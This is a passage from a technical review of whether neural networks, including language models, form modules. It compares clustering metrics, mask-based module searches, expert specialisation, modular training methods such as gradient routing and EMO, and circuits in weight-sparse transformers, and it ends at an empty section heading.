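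Some of the clustering seems to come from learning. MLPs trained on random images with random labels failed to learn the labels and clustered no better than their shuffled versions. With the dataset cut to 3,000 images, all ten networks trained without dropout memorised the labels and clustered better than their shuffled versions.

The researchers suspected that clusters form when parts of a network work independently. To test this, they trained networks to give the last digit of the sum of two digits shown side by side. After pruning, these networks had an average n-cut of 8.46, against 9.18 when shuffled. When the two digits were always the same and the network only had to identify them, the gap was much smaller, at 8.92 against 9.04. But mixing two different kinds of image in one dataset did not produce more clustering than training on each kind alone. The converters' task is like the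 mixed dataset, since their jobs serve different queries.

Filan and colleagues also tried two ways to encourage clustering. The first was to penalise the second, third and fourth smallest eigenvalues of the Laplacian, because a graph with low eigenvalues is easy to divide. In small pruned MLPs, this reduced the average n-cut from 7.11 to 5.51, but accuracy fell from 93.4 to 89.6 per cent. Without pruning, accuracy was maintained, but only one network in ten was more clusterable than all its shuffled versions.

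The second method changed only the starting weights. The researchers gave each hidden neuron one of ten labels at random, weakened the links between neurons with different labels, and strengthened the rest. After ordinary training and pruning, the n-cut on digits was 5.75 instead of 8.88, with almost no loss of accuracy. Less than half the weight was then on links between clusters. The method had a much smaller effect on convolutional networks. The labels were also random, so the procedure doesn't ensure that a cluster has a function an analyst could name.

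### Why weight clusters can miss functions

The mixed converter shows one way a graph of weights can mislead. A distance query reaches the pounds output by two paths, with strengths of 1.1 and −1.1, which cancel exactly. The graph ignores signs, so it shows two strong links between kilometres and pounds, although kilometres have no effect on pounds.

Superposition causes a different problem. In the converter with three jobs and two neurons, at least two of the jobs must use both neurons, so putting the neurons in separate clusters splits those jobs. The more features a network has per neuron, the more of them any division of its neurons will split.

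In a transformer, the residual stream is a further obstacle. If its coordinates are nodes in the graph, they link almost everything to everything else. Also, if we ignore the rescaling step, we could rotate the stream and adjust the surrounding weights to match without changing what the network computes. The rotation would generally change the network's n-cut, so the score partly depends on an arbitrary choice of coordinates.

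Clusters of neurons grouped by their weights can still carry some information about function. In *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021) tested how important clusters were to the network's performance and how coherent they were, meaning how consistently their neurons responded to the same features of the input. Even when they clustered by weights alone, they found clusters that were both important and coherent.

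But a neuron's function can be defined upstream, by what activates it, or downstream, by what it affects. Two neurons might both respond to a loop at the top of a digit, while one raises the score for 8 and the other raises the score for 9. Their functions are similar by the upstream definition but different by the downstream one.

Lange, Rolnick and Kording (2022), in *Clustering units in neural networks*, compared the two views in 249 small digit classifiers. They grouped the neurons in each hidden layer using two upstream and two downstream measures of similarity, each in two versions, and searched for the grouping with the highest Q. Groupings within each type usually agreed well, but the upstream groupings had little in common with the downstream ones. An analyst who names a group of neurons after the inputs that excite it may therefore be wrong about what the group does.

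Dropout raised Q more than any other setting Lange and colleagues tried, because the neurons in a cluster became near-copies of one another. They had expected it to lower Q by spreading functions over many neurons. They suggest that this redundancy may also explain the effect of dropout on weight clusters. If so, part of the score of the best MLP in the table comes from redundancy, which has little to do with a division of labour.

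### Finding the weights that do a job

The two jobs in the mixed converter share both neurons but no weights. Deleting the four weights that handle distances leaves a network that still converts masses correctly. A search over weights can therefore find functional modules that a search over neurons misses.

Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, ran such a search on trained networks. They froze the weights and chose a target task, such as one part of the original task. They then trained a mask, with one on/off switch per weight, to preserve performance on the target task while keeping as few weights as possible. The remaining weights are the candidate module. Inverting the mask removes exactly those weights, which shows whether the rest of the network can still perform its other tasks.

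In one experiment, networks learned to compute two separate sums, a + b and c + d, keeping only the last two digits of each. When the researchers identified and removed the weights for the first sum, a feedforward network's accuracy fell to 20 per cent on that sum but stayed at 94 per cent on the second. In an LSTM, a type of recurrent network, the figures were 2 and 100 per cent. Removing the weights for the second sum had the opposite effect, which makes this a clear double dissociation.

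This success had a drawback, since the networks had learned addition twice. Csordás and colleagues found the same tendency elsewhere. How much of a network two tasks shared depended more on whether they used the same inputs and outputs than on whether they needed the same operation. When one network had to add or multiply the same pair of numbers, the masks for the two operations overlapped most near the input and output and least in the middle. An analyst who has understood one adder in a network that duplicates operations may have to analyze the next from scratch, and the number of modules to explain can grow faster than the number of things the network can do.

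The same method worked on photographs. After the researchers removed the weights needed for only one class, a CIFAR-10 classifier got much worse at that class and only slightly worse at the others. Without its airplane weights, it tended to misclassify airplanes as birds or ships, which also appear against blue backgrounds.

Masks have two limitations as evidence. Researchers have to choose the target task in advance, as Saha and colleagues did with their eleven set tasks. Training a mask is also a search, which might assemble a working subnetwork that the original network did not use. The inverted masks make this less likely for the two sums, because the network could no longer do the task without the weights the search had found.

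### Groups of neurons in language models

In *Emergent Modularity in Pre-trained Transformers* (2023), Zhang, Zeng and colleagues looked for functional groups of neurons in T5, a dense language model, and Switch Transformer, a mixture of experts. They drew up 576 narrow tests, most of them about distinguishing two senses of a word, and scored each neuron by how well its activation predicted the answer. For T5, they sorted the neurons in each layer into 16 groups without changing the network.

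The best neurons for a function were concentrated in certain groups. In T5, 12 per cent of the groups held significantly more than their share of the neurons for language tasks such as judging sentiment, compared with 0.7 per cent of randomly drawn groups. The difference was smaller for word senses, at 34 per cent of the groups compared with 25 per cent of the random ones.

But a function can be concentrated in a few neurons without being separable from other functions. When Zhang and colleagues added noise to about 3 per cent of T5's groups, its average accuracy on language tasks fell to roughly the level of guessing. They had picked those groups for their combined usefulness on four datasets, and the noise also damaged performance on five others. The experiment therefore located neurons that many tasks depend on, but it did not show that one task can be disrupted without affecting the others.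 Switch Transformer performed almost as well when they fine-tuned it without access to the experts that specialised in a task, with an average score of 72.8 against 73.2 for the original.

Mixture-of-experts models are already divided into experts, but researchers have disagreed about whether different experts perform different functions. In *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) examined individual neurons in six of these models. They scored each neuron by the size of its contribution to the layer's output, including the weight that the router gave to its expert, and then selected the top 6.25 per cent of neurons for each kind of text, such as mathematics, medicine or code.

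Two samples of the same kind of text shared 58 to 74 per cent of their top neurons, while samples of different kinds shared 15 to 24 per cent, compared with about 6 per cent expected by chance. The neurons for one kind of text were spread over many experts, and individual experts held neurons for several kinds. But for each kind, 13 to 23 per cent of experts held an unusually large share of the neurons that were top neurons for that kind alone. Together, these experts held 66 to 83 per cent of those neurons, and the router also sent them more text of that kind.

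Expert boundaries therefore match functional divisions only partly, which helps to explain why studies of whole experts have reached opposite conclusions. An analyst who treated each expert as a module would have to describe several partial jobs for each one, and look across many experts to describe any single job. Some of the overlap within a kind of text also comes from the router, since a neuron can contribute only when its expert is active. When Zhou and colleagues adjusted for how often each expert was used, the pattern persisted, but the link between an expert's neurons and its traffic weakened.

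Experts also stabilise earlier than the neurons inside them. Zhang and colleagues found that experts' functions had largely stabilised after about 15 per cent of training, but individual neurons' functions only after about 75 per cent. Zhou and colleagues likewise found that neurons kept changing in importance inside experts whose overall ranking barely changed.

### Small groups that work across layers

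A large dense model isn't divided into experts, so researchers have to find the groups themselves. In *Discovering Decoupled Function Modules in Large Language Models*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) sorted the neurons of three Qwen2.5 models into between 5 and 20 modules according to which neurons were active on the same texts. Their method puts every neuron in exactly one module and favours modules of similar size, so it would return separate modules whether or not the model had any. They note that earlier searches allowed overlap and found a considerable amount of it. *Unraveling the cognitive patterns of Large Language Models through module communities* (2025) also reports extensive interaction between the communities it identifies in Llama and Vicuna models.

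In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) ran Llama-3.1-8B on ten million prompts and estimated which neurons in each layer most affected the predicted next token. They then built a graph linking neurons that mattered on the same prompts more often than expected by chance, and searched it for small communities. Because the links reflect joint use, neurons can be in the same community without any strong weight between them.

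To pass on a new prompt, a community had to be necessary, meaning that removing it changed the prediction, and sufficient, meaning that the prediction held when almost all the other MLP neurons in the tested layers were removed. The layers themselves also had to matter. One community of six neurons, in six different layers, makes the model choose a word that begins with a vowel after "an". Removing the six changed the probability of the model's most likely next word by 0.42 on average. Keeping only those six and four general-purpose neurons, which rank among the most influential on more than a fifth of all prompts, and removing the other 86,000 or so in those layers changed the probability by only 0.08.

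The six neurons come close to being a functional module. The larger community they belong to passed the tests on about 20,000 prompts, and 99.7 per cent of those ended in "an". The six neurons would be hard to find by removing neurons one at a time, because they contribute redundantly to the same output and losing any single one does almost no harm. Shilov and colleagues found thousands of other communities, with functions such as closing brackets, adding numbers and copying a name from earlier in the text.

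Coverage was much weaker, with communities of up to 128 neurons explaining the contribution of at least one layer on 10.3 per cent of new prompts. When explanations had to cover at least twelve of the model's 32 layers, the figure fell to 3.3 per cent. The tests also left the attention components in place, so even a successful explanation accounts for only part of how the model reached its prediction.

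### What weak clustering implies

The strong form of the claim is that interpretability can scale only on networks with structural modules. Ordinary training seems to produce weak modules at best, although the networks that Filan and colleagues compared with shuffled versions were almost all image classifiers with designs from 2016 or earlier. This finding is compatible with the strong form, which doesn't claim that ordinary networks have the modules it requires. If the strong form is right, analysts will fall behind as ordinary networks grow unless developers train them differently. Evidence against it would have to come from someone explaining a large, poorly clustered network with an acceptable amount of effort.

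Even a good score with twelve clusters would not be enough to support the argument about interpretation effort. If the number of clusters stays at twelve, each one grows with the network and soon becomes too large to understand. For the argument to hold, modules must stay small, and the share of important links that run between them must fall as the network grows. Comparing a few different architectures cannot show whether that happens.

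A network with a high n-cut can still have separable parts. The mixed converter's n-cut is no better than chance, yet its jobs separate cleanly by direction or by set of weights. Parameter decomposition is an attempt to find such parts by splitting the weights into simpler components.

The n-cut has almost no bearing on the weak form, which requires only sparse use, because the hundred-job mixed converter has sparse use without any clusters. The evidence from language models is more relevant. Shilov and colleagues cite earlier work in which researchers could often reduce the computation for a single prompt to a small group of neurons. It was unclear whether the same groups recur across prompts, which they must if an analyst is to describe a group once and reuse the description. They do recur on about a tenth of prompts, for at least one layer. The other prompts may depend on groups that the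 search missed, on directions that cut across neurons, or on computation that is spread widely. Only the last would be evidence against sparse use.

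## Does training a network to be modular make it easier to understand?

Ordinary training produces weak modules, but developers can change the training to try to strengthen them. Filan and colleagues did this on a small scale and measured success by how well the weights clustered. Later projects have mostly tried one of four changes: rewarding separation between fixed blocks of neurons, penalising long connections, giving each document its own pool of experts, or reserving part of the network for a chosen kind of knowledge.

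A direct test of whether modular training makes networks easier to understand would be to give the same analysts a modular network and an ordinary one that perform equally well, and compare how much of each they could explain in a month. None of these projects ran that test. They used substitutes, such as the size of a circuit or the damage from removing a part, which mostly measure how separate a network's parts are.

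### Rewarding separate blocks

Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Training of Neural Networks aids Interpretability*, reward separation directly. They divide the neurons on each side of a weight matrix into the same number of blocks, pair the blocks off, and measure the share of squared weight that stays within the pairs:

C = sum of squared weights inside pairs ÷ sum of all squared weights

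With two blocks, the sorted converter scores 1. The mixed converter scores 0.5, which is also what we would expect from random weights.

The researchers divided each chosen layer into equal blocks of consecutive neurons. They then trained the network by gradient descent to minimise the usual prediction error minus λ × C, with λ normally set to 40. They also tried starting from blocks found by a clustering algorithm, but the early advantage had disappeared by the end of training.

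The reward produces separation. An ordinary image classifier trained on CIFAR-10 scored only about 0.6 with two blocks. In contrast, a one-layer transformer trained with the reward solved a modular addition task completely, and every component reached full separation. Golechha and colleagues report no overall loss of performance, although a Gemma language model they tuned on chemistry questions did worse with the reward than without it.

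Blocks can affect each other substantially even when the score is high, because squaring the weights makes small ones count for very little. Suppose a neuron has 100 links of strength 1 inside its block and 300 links of strength 0.1 to other blocks. It scores 97 per cent, yet the outside links carry 23 per cent of its total weight. If the effects of those links add up instead of cancelling out, an analyst can't ignore them.

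The researchers used circuit size as a proxy for how easy a network is to understand. For each CIFAR-10 class, they used an automated method to remove the connections that contributed nothing, then counted the remaining parameters. Circuits in the ordinary network had on average 61 per cent more parameters than those in the modular one. The links between blocks made up less than 0.4 per cent of the network's 271,424 parameters, so deleting them cannot explain the difference, and training must have rearranged the circuits themselves.

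Smaller circuits give the analyst less to read, but the analyst also needs each block to have a distinct function. *Training Neural Networks for Modularity aids Interpretability* (Golechha, Cope and Schoots, 2024), a workshop paper, reported that the clusters learned smaller, disjoint circuits for the CIFAR-10 classes. An earlier version of the 2025 paper also described blocks that specialised in different classes, but the latest version no longer finds that the reward makes blocks specialise more by task. In Gemma, for example, the blocks did not specialise in different kinds of chemistry question. The paper now concludes that the modules "do not yield the interpretability benefits that were expected".

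GPT-2 small looks like a partial exception. The researchers tested the blocks by switching on only one of the four at a time. When any block in the modular version could make a given prediction, usually only one or two could. In the ordinary version, three or four often could. But the modular blocks were much worse on their own, and for about 80 per cent of the inputs none of them could make the prediction. If every block fails more often, fewer will succeed on any one input even without a division of labour.

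Golechha and colleagues suspect that their measure works at the wrong level of detail. The objective also doesn't refer to jobs, which may matter. A network can earn the full reward in its middle layers even if each block does a quarter of the work on every job. Such blocks would resemble Béna and Goodman's two groups, which were wired separately but only weakly specialised.

The paper also argues on theoretical grounds that modules shrink the analyst's search. The number of nearly orthogonal directions that fit into a layer grows exponentially with its width, so confining each feature to one block rules out most of them. Under the bound the paper uses, with an allowed distortion of 0.5, a layer of 3,072 neurons has room for about 5 × 10^41 such directions, while four blocks of 768 have room for about 10^11 in total. However, analysts never search every possible direction, and a sparse autoencoder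 learns a dictionary that is tiny by comparison. Modules also leave the network less room for superposition, which might hurt performance if the network needs that room.

### Penalising long connections

In 2023 Ziming Liu, Eric Gan and Max Tegmark introduced brain-inspired modular training, which favours short connections in artificial networks, like those in the brain. They gave every neuron a position in an imaginary space, penalised weights more heavily the further apart the neurons they connected, and swapped neurons' positions during training. They expected the resulting modules to help other interpretability methods.

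Nainani (2024), in *Evaluating Brain-Inspired Modular Training in Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested that expectation on a small classifier of handwritten digits. The circuits were supposed to detect closed loops or straight lines. To find the loop circuit, Nainani ran the network on a 3, copied in the activation of one neuron at a time from a run on an 8, and kept the neurons that moved the output most towards the output for the 8. Some of the networks compared were trained with only a penalty on the total size of the weights, which ignores distance.

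| Circuit and training | Gap between circuit's and network's output | Circuit sparsity | Search time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loops, full method | 1.27 ± 0.18 | 98.6% | 93.8 s |
| Loops, size penalty only | 2.34 ± 0.49 | 95.5% | 94.3 s |
| Loops, ordinary training | 8.94 ± 1.98 | 86.4% | 95.4 s |
| Lines, full method | 1.33 ± 0.30 | 98.4% | 84.5 s |
| Lines, size penalty only | 1.38 ± 0.27 | 95.6% | 86.1 s |
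| Lines, ordinary training | 7.12 ± 1.59 | 86.4% | 86.5 s |

The full method did far better than ordinary training, but the size penalty alone accounts for most of the improvement. For straight lines, the output gaps of the two penalised networks are too close to tell apart. The full method's circuits had about a third as many connections, but it cut search time by only about 2 per cent compared with ordinary training, and the swaps increased training memory by about half.

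A penalty on the total of the absolute weights is enough by itself to favour the sorted converter, whose total is 4.82, over the mixed converter, whose total is 6.82. But such a penalty doesn't always make a network more modular. Filan and colleagues found that digit classifiers trained with one were much less clustered than their shuffled versions. Still, anyone who credits modules with a gain in interpretability has to rule out that it came from sparse connections, which are the whole idea behind weight-sparse transformers.

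Nainani's test also assumes what the circuits mean without checking. A 3 and an 8 differ mainly in whether the loops are closed, but a circuit that distinguishes them might do so in some other way. Nainani also warns that forcing a network into modules might leave each neuron responding to several unrelated things, in which case finding the circuit would not make it understandable.

Soligo, Ferraro and Boyle (2025), in *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules*, went further and checked what the modules do. They trained small networks by reinforcement learning, in which a network learns from rewards for its actions, to move around a grid. The three tasks were to reach a goal among moving obstacles, to do the same in three dimensions, and to go to the correct one of two keys. Each network had two hidden layers of 32 neurons, and each weight added a cost to the training objective:

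cost = λ × log((length − offset) × |weight| + 1)

The offset sets how much length matters relative to size. The logarithm favours a few strong links over many weak ones. If the length term equals 1, the penalty is 1.39 for two weights of 1 and 1.10 for a single weight of 2.

Periodically during training, the researchers took the most heavily connected neurons in each layer, tried swapping each one with every other neuron in the layer, and kept the swap that reduced the penalty most. After training, they deleted weights smaller than 1 per cent of the largest in the layer and trained the network a little longer without the penalty.

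They first divided the network into modules with an algorithm that searches for a high Q. They then merged neighbouring modules whenever this improved the sum of two scores, one for how much weight stayed inside the modules and the other for how well the modules matched groups of neurons with correlated activity. The resulting modules usually handled movement along one axis each.

Switching off individual modules, by setting all their parameters to −50, supported this reading. In one three-dimensional network, switching off a module cut forward and backward moves by 83 per cent, and in one key-finding network it cut up and down moves by 95 per cent. In the obstacle tasks, switching off a module lowered the success rate but did not raise the share of moves that ended in failure, so the remaining modules still produced sensible moves. The separation was uneven in a less heavily penalised network,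 where one module's moves fell by 91 per cent when it was switched off and the other's by only 42 per cent.

These structural modules are nearly functional modules, and an analyst can say what each is for. But the tasks made this easy, because movement along one axis is largely independent of movement along another, and the inputs and outputs already had names, such as a goal's horizontal position or a step to the left. The network did not divide where the task didn't split into independent parts. In the key-finding networks, both modules kept using the identity of the correct key, however strong the penalty was.

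At the penalty strength where modules first appeared, average returns fell by 11.4 per cent in the flat obstacle task, 12.5 per cent in the three-dimensional one and 0.8 per cent in the key-finding task. Training took 17 per cent longer, although the finished networks had at most about a tenth as many parameters.

The loss of performance may be avoidable. *Breaking Neural Network Scaling Laws with Modularity* (Boopathy, Jiang et al., 2025) argues that on tasks with a modular structure, the amount of data needed grows exponentially with the number of input dimensions for ordinary networks but not for modular ones. In the paper's experiments, a training rule designed to exploit this also improved performance on new inputs. It is less clear how much of what a language model learns has a modular structure.

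Soligo and colleagues also report one case in which they learned something useful from a clearer network. A network trained to play Pong kept strong connections to the opponent's position, which revealed that it depended on the opponent following the ball. When they retrained it without that input, its performance fell only slightly. Other researchers had already noticed this flaw in Pong players, but interpretability is meant to make this kind of discovery possible. Sparsity made the connection visible, and modularity had little to do with it because the Pong network formed only one module.

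### One pool of experts for each document

*EMO* (Wang, Bhagia and Min, 2026) applies a different constraint to a much larger model. A standard mixture of experts uses few experts for any one token but most or all of them over a whole task, partly because experts specialise in things like prepositions and punctuation. A group of experts for a subject such as biology therefore can't work alone. EMO makes all the tokens in a document share a limited pool of experts, on the assumption that a document usually stays on one subject.

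The router works in three steps during training:

1. It gives each token a probability for every expert.
2. It averages these probabilities over the document and puts the d highest-ranked experts in the pool.
3. It sets the probabilities of all other experts to zero, rescales the rest, and picks each token's experts from the pool.

Suppose there are four experts, A to D, with a pool of two and one expert per token. A document's three tokens have these probabilities:

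| Token | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Second | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Third | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Average | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.23 | 0.10 |

The pool is A and B. The third token would have gone to C in a standard model, but it now goes to B.

Wang and colleagues draw the pool size d at random for each document, because a model trained with one pool size performed badly with others. Mixture-of-experts training also includes a term that spreads work evenly over the experts, and how this term is calculated proved important too. Developers often calculate it over a few documents at a time, which pushes the tokens of a single document towards different experts, so Wang and colleagues calculate it over many more documents.

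EMO has 14 billion parameters and activates 1 billion of them per token, choosing eight of 128 experts in each layer. The researchers trained EMO and a standard model with the same architecture on the same trillion tokens. They describe the two complete models as equal in performance, which is nearly right. EMO scored 0.4 points higher on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, but between 0.8 and 1.9 points lower on the other four sets of benchmarks. The largest gap was on school mathematics problems, where EMO scored 12.0 and the standard model scored 13.9.

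The difference between them is much larger when only some of the experts are available. For each subject, Wang and colleagues ranked the experts by how strongly the router favoured them on a few examples, kept the highest-ranked ones, and discarded the rest.

| Experts kept | Drop for EMO | Drop for the standard model |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | about 1 point | about 10 points |
| 12.5% | about 3 points | about 15 points |

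A single worked example was enough to choose a good subset of experts. Fine-tuning a subset of 32 experts and putting it back into the full model improved the full model, though it still did not do as well as the subset alone. So it is possible to change one part of EMO without damaging the full model.

The groups also have recognisable subjects. The researchers clustered tokens by which experts processed them, and Claude, an AI model, described the clusters. Its descriptions for the standard model included "prepositions" and "definite articles", while those for EMO included health, news reporting, and US politics and elections. Across 24 human-labelled subject areas, the sets of experts used for different subjects were much less similar in EMO than in the standard model, especially in the later layers.

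This is good evidence that parts of EMO can work alone, but it doesn't show that developers can remove a part without disturbing the rest. Wang and colleagues suggest switching off the experts for topics such as gambling or adult content as a possible future use. They also suggest monitoring which experts a model uses. For example, a mathematics answer that relied heavily on the creative-writing experts might be worth checking.

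Neither use requires knowing how an expert works, and the experiments did not examine the computation inside them. A subset with an eighth of the experts still contains well over a billion parameters. The label "health" describes the text that activates the subset, and Lange and colleagues found that grouping neurons by what activates them gives little information about what they affect. An analyst who wants to know how EMO connects a symptom with a disease can begin with fewer experts, but still has to work out how they use one another's outputs.

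### Choosing where knowledge goes

In EMO and in the networks with penalties, researchers learn what a module does only after training. Gradient routing lets the developer decide this beforehand. Ordinary training traces the error on each example backwards through the network and adjusts the weights that contributed to it. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) multiplies this signal in each region of the network by a number that depends on the example. A value of 1 lets the signal through and 0 blocks it. The whole network still takes part in the prediction, but only the chosen region learns from the example.

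Their first test used a network that compresses an image of a digit into a code of 32 numbers and then reconstructs the image. They routed the digits 0 to 4 to the top half of the code and 5 to 9 to the bottom half, and added a penalty that kept the code sparse. To check the separation, they trained a second decoder on the bottom half alone. It reconstructed 5 to 9 but produced nearly the same image for every digit from 0 to 4. Separation like this doesn't happen by itself, since a code learned from only half the digits normally works well for the others too.

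Gradient routing can also give a single coordinate of the residual stream a readable meaning. Cloud and colleagues routed the word "California" to one coordinate while training a model with 303 million parameters. That coordinate also became associated with Oregon, Sacramento and Los Angeles, which they had not routed. They call this absorption, and their explanation is that a useful feature in the routed region also reduces the error on related text, which leaves less error to build the same feature elsewhere.

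Removing a routed region is harder. In a 700-million-parameter model, the researchers routed 20 tokens related to virology to a small set of neurons. Deleting those neurons raised the model's error by 1.69 on virology text and by 1.94 on general educational text, so by a strict standard the region was not a functional module. A short period of further training on general text reversed most of the damage to performance on general text. Even after some retraining on two virology examples, the error on virology remained 0.18 above its original level, compared with 0.03 for general text. In smaller models, performance on everything else also fell in proportion to the amount of text routed.

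Later versions have reduced these drawbacks. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) sometimes switched off the reserved part while training on general text, so that the rest of the network learned to work without it. When they confined knowledge of biology to the reserved part of a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia, training on general knowledge became 6 per cent slower. Among separate models with 8 million to 64 million parameters, the larger ones leaked less knowledge from the reserved part.

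In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) add a small module of neurons to every layer for each restricted subject. One of their models has 800 million parameters and separate modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and specialist code. Developers can switch each module on or off, which gives 16 combinations from one training run. With a module off, the model did almost as badly on that subject as one never trained on it, while its general performance stayed close to that of a model trained on everything. The method worked in models of up to 5 billion parameters. As the models grew, removal became more effective relative to an ordinary model of the same size.

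*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest use of gradient routing so far. The method confined unwanted behaviour to added neurons in models of 8 billion parameters trained by reinforcement learning and models of 32 billion trained by fine-tuning. Deleting those neurons largely removed the behaviour.

These are the best functional modules that anyone has deliberately produced in language models of this size, but the experiments measure whether a capability goes away, not whether anyone can explain it. Cloud and colleagues claim only that the network's internal structure is partly understandable. They argue that developers don't need to understand a network fully if they can control the few mechanisms that matter most for safety. An analyst knows where the virology knowledge is stored because the training put it there,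 but still doesn't know how the model reasons about a virus.

The method also leaves most of the network as an ordinary shared core, which researchers still have to interpret. In Roland and colleagues' scaling runs, the restricted text was 1 per cent the size of the general dataset, and everything else went into the core. Adding modules for more subjects would help only if those subjects can be separated, and Anthropic, which collaborated on the work, acknowledges that some capabilities may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate cleanly.

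### Can people read the modules?

Shah had warned Filan that people might not recognise a network's modules even where they existed. If so, a training penalty could produce modules that score well on a measure of modularity but make no sense to an analyst. The latest results of Golechha and colleagues fit this worry well, because the blocks in their network were well separated but had no clear functions.

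The other projects did produce modules that people can name, and in each case the names had an obvious source. The grid tasks already had axes, the documents used to train EMO were mostly about one subject, and developers who use gradient routing choose the categories themselves. Golechha and colleagues, however, divided neurons into arbitrary blocks, and nothing in their training specified what each block should learn. This suggests, but does not show, that readable modules depend on a human category in the task or the data, and that training modules to be separate is not enough. The projects used very different networks, and nobody has compared the methods on the same one.

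If it is right, it helps only with the easier part of Shah's worry. Shah also expected capable systems to use concepts that people don't have yet, and developers can't route examples of a concept they have never thought of. EMO's training needs no labels, so it could in principle group documents in a way no one had noticed, but an analyst would then have to work out what the documents in each group had in common.

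The argument for modules also depends on their being small enough to hold in mind, and most modules so far are much too large. Golechha and colleagues used a few large blocks per layer, and Roland and colleagues used one module per restricted subject. EMO's subsets vary in size, but Wang and colleagues did not look inside them for smaller modules with distinct jobs. Researchers got down to parts small enough to inspect weight by weight only in the grid networks, which had 64 hidden neurons.

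## Can sparse connections do the work of modules?

Removing connections can also give a language model small parts, without requiring modules. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained transformers in which almost every weight is zero. Their training doesn't reward clusters or assign jobs to blocks. As in the random network with ten connections per part, having few connections makes a network easier to inspect but doesn't provide summaries at which a trace can stop, so the circuits would have to be small enough to follow from end to end.

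### Training with most weights at zero

The models follow the design of GPT-2, and most have eight layers. The researchers trained them on Python code. After each training step, they kept the largest weights in every matrix and set the rest to zero. They kept all the weights at first, then lowered the share they kept over roughly the first half of training, to about 1 in 1,000 in the sparsest models. They also zeroed about three quarters of the activations at many points in the network.

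In a dense transformer whose residual stream has 2,048 coordinates, every neuron can read all of them. A sparse neuron reads only a few, so spreading a concept over many coordinates uses up connections that the network needs elsewhere. Sparsity also makes the choice of coordinates matter in a way it doesn't in a dense model, because rotating the residual stream would make most of the zero weights nonzero.

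To measure interpretability, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 small tasks in which the model must choose between two continuations. In one task, it must close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In another, it must remember whether a variable holds a set or a string. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that reached a fixed error, equivalent to a probability of about 86 per cent on the right token. A node in these circuits is a neuron, a single channel inside an attention head, or a point where a component reads or writes one coordinate of the residual stream. An edge is a nonzero weight between two nodes.

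The search learns an on/off switch for each node, balancing low error on the task against leaving few nodes on. The same switches apply to every prompt in the task. Nodes that are off are held at their average activation over the training data, a method called mean ablation. Tested this way, the sparse models' circuits were sufficient and necessary for their tasks. At any given error, they had on average about a sixteenth as many edges as circuits in a dense model that predicted code equally well.

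Counting edges favours sparse networks because they have fewer edges everywhere. Zhang (2026) encountered this problem in *Sparse but Not Simpler*, which removed 70 or 90 per cent of the weights from trained vision transformers and then trained the remaining weights further. At 70 per cent, the usual pruning method doubled the gap in clustering between the network and its shuffled versions. The circuits for recognising single classes had about a third as many weights as the dense model's circuits at 70 per cent, and a ninth as many at 90 per cent. But they contained slightly more nodes, and the circuits for different classes overlapped at least as much as in the dense model.

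This probably doesn't explain all of the difference Gao and colleagues found. *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) repeated the comparison in two-layer models trained on simple stories, counting nodes instead of edges. The sparse models had smaller circuits on two of the three tasks. On the third, only two of the three sparse models did, and by a smaller margin. Zhang's networks became sparse only after learning their task, which may be why their circuits didn't shrink. A network trained with few connections can learn a different way of doing the task.

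Gao and colleagues also varied the models' size and sparsity. When the total number of weights was fixed, setting more of them to zero made the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. When they fixed the number of nonzero weights and made the model wider, the circuits got smaller and the predictions improved, since a wider model has more places to put the same number of connections. Training on more text improved predictions but generally made the circuits larger. This is a problem for scaling because developers usually make models more capable by adding text as well as width.

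### Closing a string

The simplest circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges. It relies on attention, in which the current token produces a query and each token in the text so far has a key and a value. An attention head copies values mostly from the tokens whose keys best match the query. The circuit works in two steps:

1. The first MLP layer computes two signals for each token. One is positive at any opening quotation mark. The other is positive at a double mark and negative at a single mark.
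2. A later attention head uses the first signal as its key and the second as its value. The query at the end of the string is always positive, so the head attends to the opening mark and copies its type. The model then closes the string with the same type.

The circuit's main components are two neurons, a channel for keys and queries, and a channel for values. Together they have 41 edges to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses 9 of them. Gao and colleagues were optimistic that someone could understand this circuit without data from the task, because there are so few edges to check.

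### Counting brackets

A larger circuit determines whether the model closes a Python list with one bracket or two. A channel in an early attention head detects opening brackets. The head attends equally to every token, so it averages the detector's output over the text so far, and the model uses that average as a measure of nesting depth. A second head applies a threshold, so the model outputs two closing brackets only when the average is high enough.

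Averaging is an unreliable way to count opening brackets because the result also depends on the number of tokens. Suppose the detector gives 1 for an opening bracket and 0 for any other token. Among ten tokens, two opening brackets average 0.2 and one averages 0.1, so a threshold of 0.15 separates a nested list from a flat one. If the nested list grows to 40 tokens without another opening bracket, its average falls to 0.05 and it is misclassified as flat.

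Gao and colleagues predicted this failure from the circuit and then found it in the complete model, which closed long nested lists with one bracket. Dense models of similar ability made the same mistake. The researchers also got the sparse model to close a flat list with two brackets by putting unmatched opening brackets in a comment before it. These tests are better evidence of a faithful explanation than the ablation tests, because they left the model intact and the inputs were unlike those used to find the circuit.

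The description is still less complete than the one for strings. The circuit's six channels have 283 edges to the rest of the network. Gao and colleagues also removed some redundant parts by hand and rescaled others to compensate, leaving out 59 channels and neurons with another 1,217 edges. They thought it would be hard to trace this circuit without data from the task. They chose three circuits that looked simple and interpreted them by hand, which took roughly a researcher-day per circuit.

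### Can the search invent a circuit?

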